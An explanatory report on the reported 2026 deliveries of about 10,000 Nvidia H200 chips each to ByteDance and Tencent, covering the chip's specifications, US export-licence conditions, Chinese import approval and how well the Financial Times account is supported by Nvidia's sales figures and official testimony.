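# The delivery of 10,000 Nvidia H200 chips each to ByteDance and Tencent in 2026

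## The chip, the two buyers and the two permissions a sale needs

On 18 August 2026 the Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Tencent, two of China's largest internet companies, had each received about 10,000 Nvidia H200 chips in mainland China over the previous few weeks. The newspaper's sources said Beijing let the chips in so that the country's main AI developers could keep building advanced models, according to Asia Business Daily's *China Allows Import of Nvidia H200 Chips to Mainland*.

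Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, announced the H200 in late 2023. By 2026 the chip was at least two generations behind the company's best, but it was still a large step up for Chinese buyers. Nvidia puts the H200's performance at roughly six times that of the H20, the best chip it could previously sell them, as Invezz noted in *China approves first imports of Nvidia's H200 AI chips during Huang's visit* (2026).

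### Training and inference

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers called parameters. To run the model, a computer multiplies these parameters by numbers that represent the input. A short answer from a chatbot can take trillions of multiplications and additions. Most of them do not depend on one another, so a machine can do many at once. An ordinary processor does a few at a time, while an AI chip has thousands of small arithmetic units with fast memory next to them.

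Training is the computation that builds a model from data. The parameters start more or less random. The model predicts the next token in a text (roughly a short word or part of a long one), and software measures the error, works backwards to find how much each parameter contributed to it, and adjusts every parameter slightly. This repeats over trillions of tokens. Working backwards takes about twice as much arithmetic as making the prediction. The chips in a run exchange data constantly, because their new parameters must match before the next step begins. A large run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months.

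Inference is the computation by which a trained model answers users, with its parameters fixed. The model writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip must fetch parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. Users' requests are independent of one another, so a company can spread the work over many separate machines, including machines with different makes of chip.

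Training and inference are harder to separate in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, because much of the computing is inference done for training. The model writes answers, software scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The distinction matters to Chinese companies because Chinese-made chips can take over inference more easily than training. Tencent's managers made this point on their earnings call of 18 November 2026, which the Chinese business writer 卫夕指北 (2026) describes in *小微日活3000万*. James Mitchell, the chief strategy officer, said Tencent could now run inference very effectively on a surprisingly small number of domestic chips. Martin Lau, the president, said new American limits on computing abroad would hurt training.

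### The H200's specifications

The figures below come from Nvidia's product page, but the two computing speeds are half the listed values, for a reason explained later. All the figures are for the version used in eight-chip servers. Nvidia also sells the H200 as a plug-in card, which is about 16% slower and draws up to 600 watts.

| Property | H200 |
|---|---|
| Computing speed, 16-bit numbers | about 990 trillion operations per second |
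| Computing speed, 8-bit numbers | about 1,980 trillion operations per second |
| Memory | 141 gigabytes |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.8 terabytes per second |
| Link to other chips in the server | 900 gigabytes per second |
| Maximum power draw | 700 watts |

Nvidia advertises that the H200 can perform 1,979 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 3,958 trillion on 8-bit ones. Those speeds assume "sparsity", which lets the chip skip parameters that are zero but works only if two of every four neighbouring parameters are zero. Developers rarely train large models that way, so the useful figures are half the advertised ones. Lenovo Press's *ThinkSystem NVIDIA HGX H200 141GB 700W 8-GPU Board* lists both sets of figures. Even the lower figures are peaks, and chips in a real training run get well below them because they spend part of their time waiting for data.

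Bits measure the space that each number takes up. With eight bits instead of sixteen, a number needs half the memory and the chip works twice as fast, but this introduces rounding errors that developers have to keep under control. Nvidia's newer chips can also calculate with four-bit numbers. One limitation of the older H200 is that it cannot, according to *NVIDIA H200 SXM*, a data sheet from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

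The H200 has nearly twice the memory capacity of its predecessor, the 2022 H100, and 1.4 times the memory bandwidth, but the same peak computing speed. In Nvidia's own tests, it runs inference on some language models up to twice as fast as the H100. The gap is much smaller in training, which depends more on computing speed.

At its memory bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second, an H200 needs about 29 milliseconds to read its full 141 gigabytes once. If a model filled the whole memory and needed all of its parameters for every token, one user could get at most 34 tokens a second, however fast the chip did the arithmetic. Operators get around this by answering many users at once, so that they all share each read of the parameters.

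### Why the chips come in groups of eight

One H200 cannot hold a large model. Even Hy4 flash, which Tencent released in November 2026 and which is small compared with its best models, needs two just to answer questions. It has 224 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active at a time, as IT168 reported in *腾讯Q3财报* (2026), and at one byte (eight bits) per parameter it takes up 224 gigabytes. Training needs far more memory, because the chips must also store the corrections to each parameter and a running record of earlier corrections. A common set-up uses about 16 bytes per parameter, which for Hy4 flash comes to nearly 3,600 gigabytes, or the memory of 26 chips.

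So the chips have to work as one machine, and the speed of the connections between them matters almost as much as the speed of the chips. The standard building block is a server with eight H200s, all wired directly to one another. Nvidia's own version, which it describes in *DGX H200*, has 1,128 gigabytes of chip memory in total and draws up to about 10.2 kilowatts. (Its advertised 32 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second again include the sparsity doubling. Without it the server manages about 16 quadrillion.)

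Inside a server, each chip can send 450 gigabytes per second to the others; Nvidia's figure of 900 is the total for both directions. Between servers, data travels over a network. The network card that SemiAnalysis lists for the H200 carries 400 gigabits, or 50 gigabytes, per second, which is about nine times slower. Engineers therefore split the calculations that need constant exchange among the eight chips of one server and give each server a different portion of the data. The slower network then mainly carries the corrections at the end of each training step. A cluster is a large number of such servers on one fast network.

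Ten thousand H200s fill 1,250 of these servers, which would draw about 13 megawatts at the maximum power Nvidia specifies. A buyer that puts all 1,250 in one building can use them as a 10,000-chip cluster to train a single model. That is much harder if the servers are spread over several cities, where they may be better suited to inference. The Financial Times report, as reproduced in Techmeme's *Sources*, places the chips at the two companies' "mainland China facilities" but doesn't specify whether each company's chips will be at a single site.

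### ByteDance and Tencent

ByteDance is the Beijing company behind the video apps Douyin and TikTok. Its model division, Seed, supplies the assistants Doubao and Dola, and in August 2026 it set up new departments for training data, reinforcement learning, business uses and consumer chat. TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026) also mentions early discussions about a model with more than 5 trillion parameters, which ByteDance has not announced. Holding a model of that size at one byte per parameter would take at least five eight-chip H200 servers, and training it would take many times more. In late November the Doubao team opened a test of a separate personal assistant, Xiaodou, to invited users, according to TechNode's *ByteDance opens invitation-only beta for Xiaodou personal AI assistant* (2026). The next version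 of ByteDance's video generator is reportedly due in late December, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly plans Seedance 3.0 release in late December* (2026).

Tencent, based in Shenzhen, makes video games and runs WeChat, a messaging and payment app with about 1.45 billion monthly users. Its AI models are called Hunyuan, or Hy. After rebuilding its training systems in February 2026, Tencent released a major version about every two months: a preview of Hy3 in late April, the full Hy3 in July, a preview of Hy4 on 28 August and the full Hy4 on 4 November. The full Hy4 has the same number of parameters as its preview but had much more training, IT168 reported. At its release, it ranked first among Chinese models on Agent Arena, a public comparison of AI agents.

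Tencent uses these models in WorkBuddy, an office assistant with more than 10 million daily users, and Yuanbao, a chatbot on which it has cut spending after disappointing results. WeChat has its own assistant, Xiaowei, with 30 million daily users. 卫夕指北 calculates that the new AI products reduced Tencent's operating profit by 15.2 billion yuan in the third quarter, up from 8.8 billion in the first, mostly through spending on research and development. Lau expects the next Hunyuan version to take longer because, since 16 November, the United States has required a licence before data centres abroad may supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power.

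When the H200s arrived, ByteDance and Tencent were each training new models on a tight schedule and serving hundreds of millions of users, and the chips can be used for either task.

### Two governments, two decisions

A lawful sale of H200s to a company in mainland China requires a US export licence and Chinese import approval. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, issues the licence, which allows Nvidia to sell the chips to a named buyer. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning agency, decides whether to approve each purchase.

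Washington barred sales of the H200 to China until December 2025 because it feared the chip would help the Chinese military, according to Engadget's *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips*. The Trump administration now argues that selling an older chip earns money for Nvidia and the US government and keeps Chinese developers dependent on American software, according to *Acceleration or Autonomy*, Wang and Delach's analysis of the Chinese debate about the H200. Beijing wants its AI companies to keep up with American ones, but it also wants them to buy Chinese chips, and each imported H200 could mean a lost sale for a Chinese chipmaker.

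Nvidia needs the US licence to ship the chips, and the buyer needs China's import approval to bring them into the mainland, but neither government is bound by the other's decision. The Next Web's *Nvidia's H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China* lists examples of this mismatch from the first half of 2026. Chinese customs blocked H200s in January. About two weeks later, Beijing conditionally cleared ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy more than 400,000 of them. Washington cleared around ten Chinese buyers in May, but no chips had shipped by then.

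So figures for "approved" chips are a poor guide to how many chips anyone has. Beijing can also limit where companies use the chips. Its regulators have told companies that they may use H200s in Hong Kong, which lies outside the mainland's customs border, according to *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle.

### The H20 episode

The two governments had recently quarrelled over AI chips before they considered the H200. BIS first placed broad limits on AI chips for China in October 2022. The limits applied to chips that combined high computing speed with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia sold its Chinese customers versions with slower links. A year later BIS dropped the limit on link speed and tightened the one on computing speed. Nvidia then designed the H20 to comply. It had roughly a sixth of the H200's computing speed but most of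 its memory bandwidth, so it was decent for inference but weak for training.

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped H20 exports without warning, which left Chinese companies that had built their systems around the chip exposed. Wang and Delach regard the episode as the clearest evidence for the Chinese argument that Washington can quickly withdraw permission it has granted. In July the administration said it would license the H20 again, and in August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from such chip sales to China.

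By then the resistance was coming from Beijing. In July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the H20, hidden functions that would let an outsider spy on a chip, locate it or shut it down. Nvidia denied there were any. In August officials, including some from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, asked companies including Alibaba and ByteDance why they needed H20s when they could buy Chinese chips, as Wu and Olcott (2025) reported in *China tells Alibaba, ByteDance to justify purchases of Nvidia AI chips*. That question suggests that industrial policy mattered at least as much as security. By November the authorities had urged Chinese technology companies to stop using the H20, according to iTiger's newswire story *Tencent Posts Strong Profit, Revenue Growth on Game Demand, AI Push*.

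President Trump allowed sales of the much faster H200 to China on 8 December 2025, this time in exchange for 25% of the revenue. The state-run Economic Daily argued in a commentary, cited by Wang and Delach, that a temporary loosening could not repair the trust that erratic American policy had destroyed, and that Chinese companies would keep worrying about the next interruption.

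## What the Financial Times reported in August 2026 and how well it is supported

Press accounts of the August deliveries all come from one Financial Times story by Zijing Wu. According to Reuters (2026), Wu cited two people with knowledge of the matter. Reuters could not immediately verify the story, and Nvidia did not immediately respond to its request for comment. Engadget, Asia Business Daily and other outlets took their figures from Wu, so their reports add no independent evidence.

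A person with "knowledge of the matter" could be a manager at one of the buyers, a supplier or a Chinese official. Someone at ByteDance would know how many chips ByteDance had received but might know Tencent's number only second-hand. An official who handled the approvals would know figures for both companies, but these might be the numbers approved rather than delivered.

### What Wu's sources claimed

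The main claim is that each company had received about 10,000 H200s. ByteDance and Tencent run different businesses and train different models, so the identical round number is a little odd. Wu also reported that other companies might get batches of similar size. Both details would make sense if 10,000 was a standard allotment from the Chinese authorities. In that case, somewhat fewer than 10,000 chips could have reached each company by 18 August.

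The claim that Beijing wanted its leading developers to keep training advanced models is the hardest to check, because shipping records and sales figures cannot show what officials intended. The accounts of Wu's story also don't mention any rule that reserves the chips for training, so either company could use some of them to answer users' queries.

The claim about other companies grew stronger as outlets repeated it. In the first Reuters item, Tanna wrote that a few other Chinese technology groups "could soon obtain approval" for similar shipments. The longer Reuters version referred to the groups securing the shipments rather than obtaining approval. The Next Web then wrote that other groups were "expected to secure similar volumes shortly". According to the earliest wording, Wu's sources were describing approvals that might come, and further steps remain between approval and delivery.

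Nvidia's existing stock and the reopening of orders help explain how the chips could have arrived so quickly. Goel (2026), in *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments*, writes that Nvidia had about 500,000 H200s in stock, mainly for Chinese customers. Some of its partners, including the computer maker Lenovo, had told Chinese customers the week before that they could again order products containing the chip, subject to NDRC approval.

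The reported stock of 500,000 H200s is plausible. Nvidia (2026) valued its total inventories at $31.6 billion on 26 July. Across all products, the company's costs average a quarter of the sale price. If the same is true of the H200 and it sells for $30,000 to $40,000, 500,000 of them would account for about $4 billion to $5 billion of the total. The balance sheet does not list the H200 separately, so this calculation shows only that a stock of that size would fit within the total.

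### Deliveries before August

Delivering 20,000 chips would have been a sudden change, because American officials had reported almost no deliveries in the first seven months after President Trump allowed H200 sales to China.

On 24 February, David Peters, the Commerce Department's assistant secretary for export enforcement, testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). None had arrived by May, when Washington cleared around ten Chinese buyers.

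Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who heads BIS, made the first official statement that deliveries had begun on 14 July. "There have been minimal exports of any H200s to China so far," he told the same committee, adding that "very few" had shipped, as quoted in AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In a fuller account, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, Quaggin (2026) reports that Kessler described the quantity shipped under licences for "H200s and equivalents" as "trivial". That category presumably includes comparable chips from AMD. Quaggin applies the remark to mainland China and Hong Kong together, so Kessler's testimony makes it unlikely that a large number of chips were already waiting in Hong Kong in mid-July.

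Kessler had some reason to make the number sound small, because at the hearing Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, accused the administration of weakening safeguards by licensing advanced chips for China. But the Commerce Department had given Congress a confidential list of H200 applications and their status, so members could check at least part of what Kessler told them.

The testimony and Wu's story can both be true. They are five weeks apart, and "recent weeks" could easily mean late July and early August. Kessler's information may also have been slightly out of date, since exports take time to report and count. On this reading, nearly all of the 20,000 chips reached the two companies between mid-July and 18 August. That is fast after seven months of almost no deliveries, but 20,000 chips fill only 2,500 eight-chip servers, and Nvidia apparently had far more than 20,000 H200s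 in its warehouses.

Kessler may instead have regarded several thousand chips as trivial, since even 20,000 is less than 3% of the 750,000 that ten buyers could order at 75,000 each. This seems less likely, because "very few" is an odd way to describe even 5,000 chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars apiece.

### 75,000 or 100,000 chips per company

Wu reported that the United States had cleared the companies to buy up to 100,000 H200s each. Earlier reports had put the limit at 75,000. The Next Web traced the lower figure to a Bloomberg report in March and found it again in coverage of the May approvals, including Reuters'. It found no record of a later increase and concluded that the Financial Times is the only source for the higher figure. Goel's article gives both numbers without reconciling them.

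BIS could have raised the limit without announcing it, since the licences are not public. Wu's sources might also have added something to the licensed quantity, such as purchases through a distributor, or they might have misremembered or rounded up. No good evidence favours any of these explanations over the others. Until the Commerce Department or a buyer publishes the terms, 75,000 is the safer figure because more than one news organisation reported it.

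An error here would count slightly against Wu's sources but would not much weaken the main claim. A Chinese official could know exactly how many chips had entered the mainland and still be vague about an American licence. A manager at ByteDance or Tencent should know both, so the discrepancy would be more worrying if the sources worked there.

The difference between the two limits hardly matters for these deliveries, because 10,000 chips are 13% of the lower limit and 10% of the higher one. Each company could have bought at least 65,000 more chips before reaching the American limit, so something else was keeping the batches small.

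### Mainland China or Hong Kong

The Next Web also doubted that the chips were in mainland China, because Beijing had told companies to keep the hardware outside the mainland.

That doubt seems to come from the longer Reuters summary, which omits the word "most". It says that Beijing wants the companies to keep "the hardware" outside the mainland, which appears to contradict the claim that chips had entered. Goel and Engadget both write that Beijing wants companies to keep *most* of their H200s outside, and James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, likewise applies the restriction to most of each company's American allowance. On that reading there is no contradiction, because Beijing let in a small batch for each company and wanted the rest to stay out.

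The Financial Times summary on Techmeme also places the small batches at mainland facilities, and both Reuters versions open by saying that they had been allowed into mainland China. The Next Web has no reporting of its own that puts them elsewhere. According to Engadget, the two companies did not have data centres in Hong Kong at the time, which would have made it hard to use 20,000 chips there within a few weeks.

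Wu's story is consistent about the location, but it is still the only source for it. Export figures that combine the mainland with Hong Kong cannot settle the question, and neither can Nvidia's sales figures, which also combine the two.

### What Nvidia's sales figures can show

HotHardware's *China Shifts Stance On NVIDIA H200 Chip Imports During CEO's Visit* estimates that an H200 costs $30,000 to $40,000. At that price, the 20,000 chips would have brought in $600 million to $800 million. If the chips were delivered, Nvidia's results should be consistent with a sale of that size.

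Nvidia gave its first figure for H200 sales to China eight days after Wu's story. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Colette Kress, then the chief financial officer, said that H200 products for "customers based in China", shipped under US licences, had made up less than 1% of data centre revenue. (Nvidia's financial year runs ahead of the calendar, so this quarter ended on 26 July 2026.) Two days after the call, The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026) reported these as the first H200 shipments under the new licensing scheme.

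This confirms that Nvidia had shipped licensed H200s to Chinese customers by late July, but not who the customers were or where the chips went. A sale to ByteDance would presumably count as a sale to a customer based in China whether the chips were installed in Hong Kong or Beijing.

Data centre revenue that quarter was $89.0 billion, so "less than 1%" means less than $890 million. The 20,000 chips would have made up 0.7% to 0.9% of that revenue, but a few hundred chips would also have been under 1%. Kessler testified only 12 days before the quarter ended. If few chips had left by then, Nvidia either shipped many in those 12 days or recorded much of the sale in the following quarter.

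Kress said on 17 November that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter from 27 July to 25 October, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The Hopper family of chips includes the H200. Nvidia (2026) reported data centre revenue of $107.6 billion for that quarter, so China's share had risen to about 2.2%.

| Quarter | Licensed sales to China | Equivalent number of H200s at $40,000 to $30,000 each |
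|---|---|---|
| 27 April to 26 July | less than $890 million | fewer than 22,000 to 30,000 |
| 27 July to 25 October | $2.4 billion | 60,000 to 80,000 |

The figure in the second row is more than large enough to include the August deliveries. At the estimated price, Nvidia sold three to four times as many chips as Wu had reported. The conclusion does not depend much on that estimate, because 20,000 chips would account for the full $2.4 billion only if each cost $120,000.

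Converting dollars to chips involves some uncertainty. Kress spoke of H200 products in August but of Hopper products in November, and Hopper also includes the weaker H20, so the total could include some H20s. However, Beijing had discouraged companies from using H20s since 2025, and Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) treats the announcement as being about the H200. Nvidia may also have sold complete eight-chip boards, whose price covers more than the chips. If it sold through Lenovo or another distributor, it probably recorded the sale when the distributor took the chips, which could be weeks before the final buyer had them.

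More fundamentally, Nvidia reported one total for all its Chinese customers, so the revenue cannot confirm that ByteDance and Tencent each had 10,000 H200s in August. The August deliveries could be part of the $2.4 billion, or they could fall partly in the previous quarter. The rest of the revenue could have come from other companies, as Wu's sources thought possible, or from later batches for ByteDance and Tencent, including chips for Hong Kong. In principle, a single company with a licence for 75,000 chips could have bought nearly all the chips. The revenue does support the idea that Chinese buyers were receiving H200s in quantity by the autumn.

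If Nvidia had reported only $100 million of sales across the two quarters, though, those sales could not plausibly have included 20,000 chips, and this would have counted heavily against Wu's story. The sales Nvidia did report were large enough to include them, which is the best support the story has received from a named source. The accounts by Reuters, Goel, Engadget and The Next Web do not quote ByteDance, Tencent or any Chinese ministry confirming or denying the deliveries.

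### The halt in November

Nvidia's forecasts were a poor guide to these sales. In August, a month into the quarter, it forecast total quarterly revenue of about $108 billion and assumed that none would come from data centre computing products in China. Kress cited "ongoing geopolitical uncertainty", but according to Wu, chips had already been arriving in China for weeks. Actual revenue was $115.8 billion, and sales of those products in China accounted for about 30% of the difference.

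In November Nvidia again left China out of its forecast. This time Kress, now interim chief executive after Jensen Huang resigned the week before, added that "we are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China". Reuters reported that Kress did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

The reason may lie partly with Nvidia's new leadership. Caixin describes it as much more cautious about China and reports that the board had just set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls. Harvey Jones, the company's new chair, said the board recognised that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Pressure from Washington or a lack of new approvals from Beijing could also have contributed.

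Whatever the cause, a Chinese company still waiting for its own batch of 10,000 in November could no longer expect Nvidia to ship it, though distributors might still have had some licensed chips to deliver.

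## How an H200 gets an American export licence for China

President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. He wrote on Truth Social, his social network, that he had told Chinese President Xi Jinping that sales could go to "approved customers in China and other countries", and that Xi had "responded positively". He added that 25% would go to the United States but did not make clear what that meant, according to The National's *US to sell H200 chips to China, Trump says* (2025).

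The two presidents had agreed a trade truce a few weeks earlier. American officials had considered options ranging from selling China no AI chips to selling it enough to overwhelm Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025). Nellis, Freifeld and Martina (2025) reported in *US prepared to open up exports of Nvidia H200 chips to China* that officials settled on the H200 as a compromise. Trump still refused to allow sales of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200.

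Nvidia could not ship anything yet because the post had not changed export regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the new rule on 13 January 2026, and it took effect two days later. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) quotes Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, as saying that sales "under controlled conditions will strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

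### What the January rule changed

An H200 bound for China still needs an export licence, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how officials review applications. They previously applied a "presumption of denial", refusing unless the applicant gave them a strong reason not to. Under case-by-case review, they judge each application on its merits, with no default answer. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year as a result, since companies seldom apply when they expect a refusal.

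The new policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Officials still presume that a licence should be denied if the chips would travel to China from a third country, or if a company headquartered in China wants them for a data centre elsewhere. A supplier can therefore use the new policy to sell H200s to ByteDance for a site near Beijing but not for one in Malaysia. The rule has no separate provision for Hong Kong, which American export law has treated as part of China since 2020.

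### Why the H200 passes and Blackwell does not

A chip qualifies for case-by-case review only if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

To calculate TPP, regulators multiply a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it works on. They ignore the doubling that Nvidia advertises for sparsity. Without it, the H200 performs 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit ones:

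- 16-bit: 989.5 × 16 = 15,832
- 8-bit: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The results are the same because the chip works twice as fast when the numbers are half as long. Multiplying by the bit length stops a manufacturer from making a chip look weaker by quoting its speed at a different precision. If regulators counted sparsity, the H200's TPP would be 31,664, which is over the limit.

The H200's memory bandwidth is 4,800 gigabytes per second, so the chip is about a quarter below both limits. The table shows the same calculation for other chips, using their manufacturers' published specifications.

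| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Below both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | about 2,400 | 4,000 | yes |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | yes |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | 8,000 | no |

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) names AMD's MI325X alongside Nvidia's H200 as an example of a chip that qualifies. BIS probably set the limit on total processing performance (TPP) at 21,000 to include the MI325X, since that chip's TPP is just below it.

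The bandwidth limit matters mainly for inference. Without it, a manufacturer could sell China a chip with modest computing speed but very fast memory, which would be excellent for answering users' queries.

Unlike the 2022 controls, the rule does not limit the speed of the links between chips, although the exporter has to report that speed. Chinese buyers therefore get the H200's full link speed, which makes it easier to train a model on many chips together.

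### Supply for American customers

A chip below the limits gets case-by-case review only if the exporter certifies that it meets a list of conditions, or commits to certifying this before export. Otherwise the presumption of denial applies.

Several conditions are meant to stop Chinese orders from displacing American ones. The exporter must show that it will not delay any American customer's order to fill a Chinese one. This applies to all the exporter's advanced chips, so Nvidia could not delay an American Blackwell order to supply H200s to Tencent. The test allows for "normal lead times", which leaves some room for argument when every customer is already waiting months.

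The exporter must also certify that the Chinese order will not divert factory capacity from similar or more advanced chips for American users. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes both the H200 and Blackwell for Nvidia using closely related processes, so a new batch of H200s could take capacity that TSMC would otherwise have used for Blackwell.

Nvidia reportedly had H200s in stock, and selling chips that were already made would not have taken up factory capacity, so it could have met both conditions fairly easily for a few batches of 10,000. Meeting them would have been harder if Chinese companies had bought every chip they were licensed to buy, because Nvidia would probably have had to make more.

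### The 50% cap

The rule limits China's shipments of a chip to half the amount American customers have received. BIS's introduction to the rule measures that amount by the number of chips, while the regulation itself uses their combined TPP. For a single model such as the H200, the two limits are the same because every chip has the same TPP.

The American total counts H200s shipped to customers in the United States from the chip's first commercial shipment to the date of the licence application. To export 75,000 H200s to China, Nvidia must have shipped at least 150,000 to American customers. The Chinese total covers all buyers together, so exporting 75,000 chips to each of ten companies would require American shipments of 1.5 million. Nvidia has to give BIS the American figure but does not publish it, so outsiders cannot work out how close the company is to the cap.

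The cap also makes it pointless to design another chip specially for China, as Nvidia did with the H20. The cap is half of a chip's American total, so it would be zero for a chip that has never gone on sale in the United States. BIS adds in its summary that a chip must already have been commercially available in the United States when the rule came out.

### Laboratory tests

Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claims. It checks their TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the speed of their links. The laboratory can test a sample that it picks from each batch.

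The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the tests there and have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason. Exporters that use it then lose access to case-by-case review until they find another, so BIS could interrupt shipments without revoking any licences.

The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its press statement that the tests verify the chip's "performance and security", but the rule lists only technical specifications and functions for the laboratory to check. It does not specifically require a search for hidden weaknesses or backdoors.

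### Customers, remote access and military use

The exporter has to describe the buyer's physical security and explain how the buyer screens its own customers. The screening matters because ByteDance and Tencent both have cloud businesses that rent out computing power, and a prohibited customer could rent H200s from them instead of buying its own.

The exporter must give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) a list of any customers who will rent the chips and are based in, or have a parent company based in, China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Cuba, Venezuela or Macau. A buyer that rents out computing power also may not transfer the weights (parameters) of a model trained on the chips to any user not disclosed in the licence, unless BIS agrees.

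Tencent has published the weights of several of its models for anyone to download. Read literally, that restriction would stop it from doing the same with a model trained on licensed H200s. The rule contains no exception for published weights, and BIS may not have considered them when it wrote the rule.

The exporter must also confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, or for work on missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. No company on the Entity List, the BIS blacklist of foreign organisations, may take part in the sale or use the chips remotely.

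Many of these conditions are hard to verify. Nvidia can measure a chip's speed before shipping it, but it relies largely on the buyer's word about later conduct. BIS promises to check the certifications routinely, using whatever methods it considers appropriate, but American officials need the Chinese government's cooperation to inspect a data centre in China. The conditions on supply and performance, which officials can check in the United States, are therefore likely to be more effective than those on use.

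### The 25% payment

The January rule does not mention the 25% that Trump had announced. The government collects it as a tariff when the chips enter the United States on their way to China, as Reuters reported in November.

The US charges for these exports through an import tariff because its Constitution forbids taxes on exports. A charge on chips as they left for China would have invited a legal challenge. The 15% revenue agreement of August 2025 had raised the same problem.

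TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan. According to Tom's Hardware, they then go to the United States for inspection, where the government collects the duty, and back across the Pacific to China. The licence also requires this detour, because the new policy covers only exports from the United States and the laboratory tests must take place there. If Nvidia shipped the chips straight from Taiwan to Shenzhen, officials would review the licence application with a presumption of denial.

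A 25% charge on the estimated price of $30,000 to $40,000 comes to $7,500 to $10,000 per chip. The government would have received $150 million to $200 million for the 20,000 chips in the August deliveries. The charge would be about $600 million on the $2.4 billion of licensed sales that Nvidia reported for the quarter to 25 October.

These figures assume that the tariff applies to the full sale price, but customs officers charge tariffs on a product's declared value when it enters the country, which can be lower than what the final customer pays. It is also unclear whether Nvidia bears the cost or passes it on to Chinese buyers.

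### The licences approved by May 2026

By May, BIS had cleared around ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. It had also approved several distributors, including Lenovo and Foxconn. Nvidia can sell to a distributor, which supplies the chips to the final buyer, often inside a finished server.

Licence applications are normally confidential, but on 19 November Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his powers under the Export Control Reform Act to publish information about them, as the committee announced in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

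Exporters applied to send about 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026. BIS had approved 879,868 of them, or about 26%, by 11 May, according to International Business Times' *US Approved 880,000 AI Chips For China. Pentagon-Linked Firms On List* (2026).

| Buyer | Chips approved by 11 May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 |
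| BYD | 4,000 |
| Others | about 608,000 |

ByteDance's chips are presumably among the "others". The Tencent figure includes subsidiaries, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). That may be why it is twice the 75,000 that most reports gave as each company's limit. The figure may also include AMD chips.

Tencent's August delivery was therefore less than 7% of what BIS had approved for Tencent alone. BIS had approved only a small share of applications by May, but it may still have been reviewing some of the rest. Some applications may also overlap, for example if two distributors each applied to supply the same buyer.

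BIS kept approving buyers after May. In July, a unit of the telecoms equipment maker ZTE and two other Chinese companies were among the latest to receive permission for advanced Nvidia and AMD chips, Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters.

### Pressure on BIS staff

Officials decide how strictly to apply the conditions. Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Two of them said he had sometimes told staff to approve exports over the objections of other government departments. Stanciuc (2026) summarised the story on 19 November 2026 in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*.

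Overruling an objection is not in itself improper. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy normally review such applications, but none has a simple veto. A department that disagrees with the Commerce Department can appeal to a higher committee. The published summaries do not allege that Kessler told staff to ignore a condition in the rule, which would be a more damaging claim.

The sources placed the pressure in "recent months", most likely the summer and autumn of 2026, but Tencent and ByteDance already had clearance by May. The report may therefore apply more to later buyers than to the licences behind the August deliveries.

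Other reporting raises doubts about how carefully BIS checked the companies involved. According to a New York Times investigation described in Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), BIS cleared Beijing New Matrix to assemble H200 servers even though the company had an empty office and ties to Wise Road, a blacklisted investment firm. Mast has also questioned Nvidia's plan to rely on New Matrix and another company, Maginfra. Server assemblers handle the chips before the final buyer does, so weak checks on assemblers could let chips go missing even if ByteDance or Tencent kept every promise.

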